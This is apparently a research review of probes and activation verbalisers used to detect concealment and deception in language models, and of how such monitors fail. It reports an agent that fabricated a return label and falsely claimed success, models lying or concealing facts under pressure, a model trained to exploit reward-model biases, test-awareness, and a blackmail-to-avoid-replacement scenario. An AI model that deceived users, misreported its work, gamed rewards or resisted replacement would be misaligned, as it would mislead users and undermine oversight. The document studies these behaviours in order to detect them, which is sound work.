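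In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict, from the activations of a single run, whether semantic entropy would be high or low. The labels come from the model's own samples, so training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The probes also detected wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained on correctness. A plausible reason is that uncertainty looks similar across topics, while the features that distinguish right from wrong answers vary more.

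In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) predicted consistency for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think ten times on each prompt. The target for each run was the share of the other valid runs that reached the same answer. For example, if five valid runs answer A, A, A, B and B, the target is 2/4 for each A run and 1/4 for each B run. The average target is 0.4, which equals the pairwise agreement rate.

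Levy and colleagues' forecaster started as a copy of the model. It takes in the prompt, reasoning and answer from one run. An attention layer pools its activations over all tokens, and a small network then produces the forecast. It predicted how consistent the model's output would be across reruns better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given only the text, and better than the probability of the final answer did. It also used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. After training on two of the three datasets, it could adapt to the third with at most 600 more training steps.

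This helps in deciding when to trust an answer, but it reveals little about which layers encode consistency. The training changes the whole copy, so the forecaster can compute things that the original model doesn't. Performance fell when Levy and colleagues trained only the parts added on top and left the copied model unchanged, which is closer to ordinary probing. Comparing probes on each layer of the unchanged model would better show where the signal is.

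### Consistent errors

Predicting consistency doesn't help detect errors that a model repeats every time. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Sydney" in all ten samples, the agreement rate is 1 and the semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had always answered "Canberra".

*DECK* (2026) tested probes on such consistent errors. On data like their training data, the probes scored between 0.70 and 0.74 at every layer tested, but they transferred poorly to other data. The activations therefore contain some signal associated with these errors, but the similar scores give little reason to prefer one layer, and the poor transfer suggests that much of the signal may be specific to the dataset. A researcher who finds a layer with a clearly higher score would still need to test the probe on new topics and compare consistent errors with consistently correct answers. Without that comparison,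 the probe could succeed by separating uncertain answers from confident ones.

### Consistency between a statement and its opposite

A model's internal states can also be inconsistent with one another, regardless of its outputs. CCS can be used to measure this, because it looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adapts CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements, and checks whether the probe's probabilities reverse when the meaning of a statement does. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its opposite are consistent, but 0.9 for both is a contradiction.

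The study applied this measure to 16 language models and found that scores differed between architectures and between layers. As a control, it replaced the negating word with a meaningless marker. Models that had separated the statements well then scored lower, which suggests that their probes had depended on the negation's meaning and not just on the presence of an extra word.

CCS training rewards this kind of consistency, so the score is informative only on pairs that the probe didn't see in training. Even on those pairs, any feature that reverses between the two statements in a pair can score well, which is also a weakness of CCS. The score also measures a different property from the agreement rate. A model could represent a statement and its opposite consistently at layer 15 and still answer two paraphrases differently, because later layers can respond to the wording.

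## Finding signs that a model is concealing what it knows

A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia may never have learned the right answer, or it may be withholding it. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have searched activations for signs of concealment, mostly by training probes on honest and deceptive examples. The main difficulty is that the two groups of examples nearly always differ in other ways too, such as the instruction in the prompt.

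### Ruling out other explanations

To show that a model is concealing a fact, researchers need evidence that it has the fact, and that it withheld or denied it where an honest answer would have included it. They also need to rule out some more ordinary explanations:

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model lacks the fact | No fair test brings the fact out |
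| Error | The model has the fact but gets the answer wrong | Failures depend on wording, length or chance, whoever is asking |
| Refusal | The model openly declines to answer | The reply makes no false claim and doesn't feign ignorance |
| Role-play | The model says something false as part of a game or story | The user asked for fiction and knows that it is fiction |
| Concealment | The model withholds or denies the fact and presents its answer as honest | Separate evidence that it has the fact, and failures that depend on the topic, the audience or an incentive |

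Evidence that the model has the fact must come from a source other than the probe being tested, preferably a prompt that states the fact, a tool that has returned it, or the model's own answers in other circumstances. Otherwise, if the probe wrongly scores a statement as true, its error would be counted as a correct detection of concealment. Even a high probe score for the right answer isn't enough to show concealment, because the model may fail to express information it has for other reasons.

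*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind of evidence. It studies agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and shopping apps. An automated judge compares what an agent tells the user with the record of what the agent had done and observed by then. If a tool returns an error at turn 5, the judge treats the agent as knowing about it only from turn 6.

In one task, agents had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent failed but honestly told the user why. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

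Zhang and colleagues divide misleading reports into falsification (an explicit false claim), equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem) and concealment (leaving out a known fact that the report should include). Concealment in the broader sense also covers denying a known fact, which they would count as falsification. But they count a claim as falsification whenever the record contradicts it, so the category may also include careless claims of success.

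### Where the examples come from

The easiest way to get examples of concealment is to instruct a model to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) asked Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). One prompt asked for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones. Knowing which prompt a model received doesn't establish whether it lied, because 29% to 41% of the answers under the second prompt, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. Instructed deception is also close to role-play, since whoever wrote the prompt wants a false answer.

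Another option is to train a model to keep a secret. A password-locked model, for instance, answers questions about some topic only if the prompt contains a password, and those answers prove that it has the information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) object in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that such training may leave a narrow trace that is easy to find for reasons unrelated to the method under test. The objection also applies when verbalisers recover secret words from such models.

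Casademunt and colleagues used models that companies had already trained to censor political topics. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, with over 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, and a different model checked them. Qwen3-32B openly refused to answer only 6% of the time, but about 37% of its responses contradicted at least one of these facts.

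There is good evidence that these models have the information. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly conveyed 26% of the facts across ten responses per question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty, it conveyed 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

This alone doesn't show that the model treats its usual answers as false, because it may have learned both an official account and a critical one, and repeat whichever fits the context. But when Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own responses as if another model had written them, it classified 81% of the untruthful ones as deceptive and only 8% of the truthful ones. This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the false answers. Censored models are the most convincing of these test beds, although their falsehoods all concern one area of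 politics and history.

### What a probe learns from an instruction

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced the probe that many later studies start from. The probe's training examples come in pairs with the same response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". In one, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive person. A logistic probe learns to predict which instruction the model received from its activations over the response. Because the responses are identical, the probe can't rely on differences in wording.

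*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming. Casademunt and colleagues reproduced the result on role-playing scenarios, using layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.963. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it detected 86.7% of the deceptive responses.

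This is impressive transfer for a probe trained on simple facts. But its training examples were labelled by the instruction, so it could score well in some tests by detecting that the prompt asks for deception. Kumar's results on the Gemma 3 models suggest this happens. Kumar trained probes on the last token of the models' own honest and deceptive answers, and the probes' AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers at all four model sizes. Attention can bring information about the system prompt to the last token in these layers, so detecting the prompt is a simpler explanation for the high scores than an early representation of deception.

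Kumar recognised this problem and excluded the first 30% of the layers when choosing the best one. This doesn't remove the confound, because the residual stream can carry information about the prompt from the early layers to all the later ones. Beyond 30% depth, the AUROC stayed above 0.996 up to the final layer, so which layer comes out best is mostly chance. Across resamples of the data, the best layer ranged from layer 1 to layer 32 in the 34-layer model.

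Comparing responses to the deceptive prompts gives more direct evidence. If the probe detected successful lies, it should score them higher than the correct answers that models gave despite the instruction to lie. But the AUROC against honest cases was nearly the same for both. It was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for correct answers in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the largest model. Kumar notes that the probe might still be detecting an intention to deceive, which a model could have even when it fails. These data aren't enough to determine whether the probe detects that intention or the prompt itself.

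If probes mostly learn about the instruction, its wording should strongly affect how well they work elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the responses, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

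These percentages suggest that someone who has already narrowed the choice to a few later layers would gain more from testing other instructions than from testing more layers. They don't show that layers hardly matter in general, because how much variance a factor explains depends on how widely it varies, and for Gemma the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

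A probe trained only on honest examples has a related problem, which Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates with a game. In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
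|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main version, the user's message also assigns a letter to each value, and the model answers with a letter. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't identify the prescribed answer just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

A truth probe trained only on ally trials can't distinguish the secret bit from the prescribed answer, because the two are always the same on those trials. A probe for either would have the same training data and labels, so it would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials wouldn't help, and a perfect score on new ones wouldn't show which of the two the probe had learned. Ally trials are still a natural choice for training a monitor, because honest examples are easy to collect and the model may not have been caught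 lying yet.

On rival trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposite labels. Suppose the probe gives two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 the scores 0.7 and 0.2, and two with a secret bit of 0 the scores 0.9 and 0.6. Of the four pairs that match a 1 with a 0, only one is in the right order for truth (0.7 against 0.6), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The labels swap for the prescribed answer, so the other three pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs always sum to one, because each pair is either in the right order for exactly one label or a tie that counts as half for both. An AUROC near zero for truth therefore means an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

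Jayabahu tested this on Gemma-2-9B after training it with rewards for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In the evaluation, it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, which separate the two labels, scored 1.000 in every run.

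The choice of layer would have changed the conclusion. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed, it also scored 1.000 on rival trials at some earlier layers. The reversal appeared only in later layers, where the model is closer to producing the prescribed answer. The algebra is the same as for negated statements, with the user's role in place of negation, but the reversal for negation came in the early layers.

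The ally-trained probe doesn't always reverse. It scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two reward-trained models that gave rivals false answers about half the time. Each had learned to give every rival the same value. A model that always answers "0" is wrong only when the bit is 1, so its apparent deception rate is about 50% even though its answer doesn't depend on the truth. Researchers can detect such cases by calculating the deception rate separately for each bit value.

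### How much the secret-bit game can show

The mixed probe's perfect score has two main limits. First, the prompt states the bit. The probe reached 1.000 by layer 4, so it may be detecting a copy of the input rather than anything the model worked out.

To address this, Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues, and the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The late rise is evidence against simple copying. However, reward training did not produce a model that reliably deceived rivals in this version, and the instructed models deceived them only part of the time. Reliable deception, a reversed probe and a perfect mixed probe therefore occurred together only when the prompt stated the bit.

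The other limit is that the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained probe about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal amounts of data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A lack of data seems unlikely to explain the reversal itself, because a probe that had learned too little would score near 0.5, whereas 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which a researcher won't have when monitoring a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

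A direction that predicts the truth perfectly may also have little influence on the model's answer. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful when the secret bit was 1. In an instructed version of the model, the ally-trained direction changed the share of truthful answers more than the mixed one did, although it predicted the truth less accurately.

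Aliasing also affects probes trained with the instruction as the label, because the instruction matches lying only if the model lies whenever the prompt tells it to and never otherwise. If a model always tells the truth under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the instruction matches the model's behavior in 80% of a balanced dataset. In the other 20%, the model told the truth despite being instructed to lie, and these cases can show whether a probe follows the instruction or the lying. In Kumar's data, the probe scored such cases like the lies, so it followed the instruction.

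### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to know whether a model's activations change between two conditions, such as two prompts or two stages of training. They can train a new probe in each condition (a refitted probe) or train one probe and apply it unchanged in both (a frozen probe). If a refitted probe's score drops, either the activations have changed or the new probe has learned a different direction.

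Frozen and refitted probes can give opposite results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 instructions to deceive rivals and trained a probe on only the ally trials from one of them. This frozen probe had AUROCs for truth between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14 instructions. Refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

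The model's weights were the same throughout, and the bit could be read along one direction under every instruction. The two probes under the same instruction also used the same activations, so the gap between 0.080 and 0.986 comes entirely from the probes. Someone with only the refitted scores could still have concluded that some instructions made the model hide the truth.

A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred bit reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the model still held the information, but in a different direction. It makes sense to report both scores, and to treat a drop as evidence of lost information only if a refitted probe with well-separated labels also fails. Training can change what a probe detects, so researchers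 should retest the probe whenever the model is updated.

### One layer for many kinds of deception

Even a probe with well-separated labels may work for only one kind of deception. On MASK, a benchmark that asks models about a fact neutrally and again under pressure to lie, Natarajan and colleagues' standard instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.374 for facts the model knew. Instructions about lying under social pressure raised this to 0.697. Over ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, and the probe that did best on held-out validation examples averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose the instructions.

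Layer-20 probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The layer therefore contains some signal that separates honest from deceptive responses in nearly every dataset, though part of that signal may be specific to how each dataset was made. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which instruction probes raised false alarms on fiction and role-play. If an organisation knows which kind of deception worries it, training a probe on that kind seems more promising than searching for a universal deception layer.

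Kumar tested whether probes transferred poorly because of the layer they were trained on. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs, so it mostly ranked them the wrong way round. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset lowered the average AUROC over all pairs of datasets from 0.602 to 0.574. The probe's direction seems to matter more than the layer here, but the 0.602 doesn't match the average of about 0.42 in Kumar's main transfer results, and Kumar doesn't explain the difference.

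The layer may matter more when only the style of the answers changes. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, such as formal, poetic and sarcastic. In the largest model, a probe trained on plain answers at layer 27 fell to an average AUROC of 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the first probe failed because its training data was too narrow.

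However, this second experiment used layer 34. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so the additional training data added only 0.062. Kumar attributes the change in the plain probe's scores to the change of layer. If that is right, most of the improvement came from choosing a better layer. Something else may also have changed between the experiments, because the plain probe's scores rose in the 4-billion-parameter model as well. Either way, a layer that looks best on plain answers may be a poor choice for more varied ones, so researchers should include some variation in the data they use to choose a layer.

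Yoo and Skapars tried to improve transfer without using examples from the target dataset. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each main axis of variation in the role-playing data, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to generalise. Restricting the probe to the 19 axes with the best ratings raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The method is a practical way to avoid some features specific to the training data, but Yoo and Skapars tested it on only one model and one layer.

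### Sweeping the layers of censored models

Casademunt and colleagues used censored Qwen models to test how these probes perform when nobody has told the model to lie. They trained the probes on pairs of instructions to give accurate or inaccurate information. They tried ten pairs at every layer and compared the results on role-playing scenarios, TruthfulQA and responses to ten questions about censored topics. They chose layer 47 for Qwen3-32B and layer 20 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

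These sweeps are weak evidence about where the models encode falsehood. At the chosen layers, the AUROC was about 0.8 on role-playing, but on the ten censored questions it was 0.553 for the larger model and 0.555 for the smaller one. Scores this close to chance, on so few questions, are little help in identifying the best layer. The choice probably depended mostly on role-playing, where the probe may be detecting an instruction.

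On the 90 test questions, the probes did better than these scores suggest:

| Method | Qwen3-32B: untruthful flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 86% | 43% | 69% | 3% |
| The model judging its own response | 81% | 8% | 96% | 29% |

The researchers excluded responses that were partly true and partly false, which makes the task easier. For the larger model, asking it to judge the response worked clearly better than using the probe. For the smaller model, the two methods had nearly the same balanced accuracy (83%), but the probe missed more falsehoods and the model raised more false alarms. Probes take much less computation, but reporting only their scores would leave out how well simply asking the model works.

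The 43% figure also suggests that a threshold calibrated on ordinary chat may not work for politically sensitive topics. Casademunt and colleagues calibrated the probes to flag about 1% of ordinary chat responses, but on these topics the probe for the larger model flagged truthful responses far more often. It may partly be detecting the topic, or the model's caution about it. Harmless examples for calibration should therefore include truthful answers on the topics where concealment is likely.

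### Classifiers that read only the output

If a model can judge its own false answers, concealment might also leave traces in ordinary text. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) looked for these traces in text unrelated to the hidden topic. They made models conceal what they knew about one of five topics, such as athletes or philosophy, and then asked them for short stories. A small language model read the stories and classified the model that wrote them as honest or concealing. The stories themselves don't deny anything, so this tests for a general tendency to conceal.

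The classifiers were right about 98% of the time when the concealment came from training and about 63% of the time when it came from a prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifiers may have detected damage from the training rather than concealment.

The classifiers did no better than chance at detecting prompted concealment in larger models. Ashok and colleagues tested Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They summarise the result as a failure on models above 70 billion parameters, though OpenAI has not published the sizes of its three models. The classifiers failed even when trained on stories from the model under test. They gave every story the same label, and larger classifiers had the same problem.

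This result concerns classifiers that read outputs, not activations. It is no evidence that probes fail above 70 billion parameters, and the instruction probe on Llama-3.3-70B worked well on role-playing. The result also doesn't cover trained concealment at that scale. Trained concealment stayed detectable in every Qwen3 model tested, but the largest had 32 billion parameters. The result is a problem for auditors who can only use a model through a service that adds its own hidden prompt. An auditor who controls the full prompt can leave out any instruction to conceal.

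### Rare concealment and false alarms

A high AUROC isn't enough for a monitor, which has to work at a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested probes on transcripts of Gemini models carrying out everyday tasks under pressure, such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. Gemini's activations aren't public, so the researchers ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its layer 27. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for all three kinds of misleading report had 0.943. At strict thresholds, however, both missed most of the cases:

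| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsification detected | Any misleading report detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Only 39 transcripts contained misleading reports, and 37 of these were falsifications, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well the probes detect facts that an agent leaves out. The probes also use GLM's activations rather than Gemini's, so they can detect only what GLM computes from the transcript. They could not have found anything that Gemini concealed without leaving evidence in the text.

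Strict thresholds matter because concealment may be rare. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which involve concealment. It detects 60% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. It will flag 6 of the 10 concealing transcripts and about 20 of the 990 honest ones (990 × 0.02 = 19.8). The share of alarms that are right is

6 / (6 + 19.8) ≈ 0.23

so more than three quarters of the alarms are false. This can still be useful, because someone who reads 26 transcripts finds 6 of the 10 cases, instead of having to read all 1,000. It would be a bad basis for any automatic penalty or for a claim that a particular transcript involves concealment.

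The same monitor's alarms would be correct much more often if concealment were common. If 250 of the 1,000 transcripts involved concealment, the monitor would flag 150 of them and 15 honest ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. In *AgentDecept*, the share of transcripts that the judge considered deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tasks were designed to create pressure, so rates in ordinary use may be lower.

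A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily make alarms more reliable. If the table's detection rates for falsification applied to whole transcripts, and 1% of transcripts involved falsification, about 16% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 22% at 2%, and 17% at 5%. The strictest threshold does worst because it misses so many real cases.

The false-alarm rates in the table are per turn, and agents in this benchmark took 16 turns on average. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁶). With 10 concealing transcripts in 1,000, only about 2% of the flagged transcripts would then involve concealment. The real share is probably higher, because false alarms are likely to cluster in certain transcripts. Measuring the false-alarm rate on whole transcripts would make this estimate unnecessary.

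## Choosing which layers and tokens to explain in words

A verbaliser describes an activation in words and can mention properties that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can only test for a property that a researcher has already thought of. But each description takes far more computation than a probe's score, and a fluent description can be false. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to describe, and they need a way to check the descriptions.

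### Three ways to turn an activation into text

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text, stores the activation at one token and patches it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The model's continuation serves as the description of the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure of inserting the activation at each layer of the second run in turn. They counted Patchscopes as right if any output contained the answer, which gives it 32 attempts in a 32-layer model.

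An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the residual stream h at each placeholder to

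h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation from the target model. The rescaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so activations from different layers arrive at the same strength. The oracle never receives the original text. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations.

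Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbaliser takes in an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor takes in only this text and tries to recover the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the NLA reads. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

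L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over activations and explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and those that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards.

This loss does not require the text to be readable. An untrained copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. This gives the verbaliser a readable style, which mostly persists through later training.

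### What the reconstruction score measures

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average, and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The fine-tuning on summaries typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

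An explanation with an FVE of 0.7 leaves out 30% of the variance, so it could completely miss a direction that accounts for only 1% of the variance but determines the model's answer. FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training, but it did best on four of five tests of whether explanations contained information known to be present. This comparison is only suggestive because the three target models differ.

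A high FVE doesn't guarantee sensible text. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced increasingly garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information. But removing contradictory claims lowered the FVE substantially, so the incoherent parts of an explanation also help the reconstructor.

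### Which layers the methods read

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds a fourth design, in which one language model describes activations from several others. A trained adapter converts each activation into a series of vectors that this shared decoder can read as if they were tokens. The methods differ in how much work it takes to try another layer:

| Method | Layers | Cost of another layer |
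|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Any | None |
| Activation oracle | Trained at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target's depth; the main tests use 50% | None at these depths |
| NLA | One fixed layer | A new verbaliser and reconstructor |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | One layer for each adapter | A new adapter |

Each released NLA reads a single layer because training one takes so much compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The open NLAs read layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, 32 of Gemma-3-12B, 41 of Gemma-3-27B and 53 of Llama-3.3-70B, all about two thirds of the way through. A plausible reason for this depth is that the model has interpreted most of the text by then but has not yet reduced it to a prediction of the next token. That would justify two thirds as a general default, but the best depth for a particular concept may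 differ.

Separate training also makes layers harder to compare. If the adapter for layer 10 gives worse descriptions than the one for layer 20, layer 10 may contain less information, or its adapter may have learned less. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* presents its descriptions as showing what can be recovered from a layer rather than as causal explanations, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show which layer the model uses.

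Some test results also depend little on which layers are read. Li and colleagues used LatentQA, the predecessor of activation oracles, to ask about simple relations, such as a country's currency. They scored 0.64 when they averaged over layers 1 to 15 of Llama 3 and 0.61 at layer 15 alone, and nearly all of this difference came from one of the six relations. In early experiments, including the later layers made the results worse, perhaps because the first half of the network preserves the words of the prompt better than the second. Since these questions are easy to answer from those words, they are a poor guide to where a model holds a plan or a secret.

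### Evidence that the layer matters

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description refers to something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model at the line break along the difference between the two reconstructed activations.

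When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a layer other than the one the NLA reads, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

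A related test gives some support to the layer explanation. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. But the model differed as well as the layer, so either could explain the different results.

The clearest evidence comes from a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias in a layer just before the midpoint, and an NLA that read this layer produced explanations that mentioned the motive of exploiting these biases. NLAs at two thirds of the depth didn't mention the motive, although they often mentioned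 the individual biases. An auditor using only the later layer could therefore have found the chocolate bias but missed the motive behind it.

This is a blind spot for one concept, and a good average score wouldn't reveal it. It is also a reason to choose the layer based on where the relevant information affects the answer, because an NLA's default depth may be too late.

The first third of the network is probably a poor place to look, since even Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens produced mostly noise there. A trained verbaliser might do better, because it isn't restricted to a linear map. It can also write whole phrases, so it may be able to describe a concept that spans several tokens at a layer where a lens shows only fragments.

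The prompt matters as well as the layer, since the same lens showed the word "past" only when the question called for it. It makes sense to run a verbaliser on prompts that require the suspected information, and to try more than one before concluding that a layer lacks it.

### Random tokens miss rare information

The NLAs for Claude generate about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one study, they explained 50 random tokens of each response and checked whether any explanation indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They found such an explanation in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's output never mentioned a test.

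The method failed on a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it in writing. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and only a small part of them expressed the suspicion. If that part is 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). But random sampling doesn't fully account for the failure, because even the explanations of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

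### Predicting which tokens are worth explaining

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this choice, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied the four open NLAs to every token of their transcripts, producing 4.7 million explanations. Two of the four datasets contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take over the model's task. The other two concern concealment. Liars' Bench contains honest and lying responses, and the other uses "taboo" models, which hint at a secret word that they have learned never to say. Liars' Bench covers two of the models and the other datasets cover all four, giving 14 combinations of model and dataset.

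Another language model read each explanation in isolation and judged whether it was about the threat in question. It judged between 1% and 30% of explanations relevant on three datasets, and between 68% and 86% on Tensor Trust, a set of human-written attacks. The Tensor Trust prompts tell the model to protect an access code, so even a model that was only following its instructions produced explanations that the judge accepted.

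On OpenPromptInjection, the other injection dataset, tokens inside the injected text had relevant explanations 13 to 66 times as often as other tokens in the same user message. This is a good check because choosing tokens is useful only if relevant explanations are concentrated in some of them.

Torrielli and colleagues then tested thirteen signals that a single run of the model provides, before anyone generates an explanation:

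| Family | Signals | Best single signal in |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How unlikely the token was; uncertainty about the next token; variation in that uncertainty; how much the token changed the prediction | 0 of 14 combinations |
| Attention | Share going to the supplied context; how little goes to the first four tokens; disagreement between heads; a combination of the first two | 3 of 14 |
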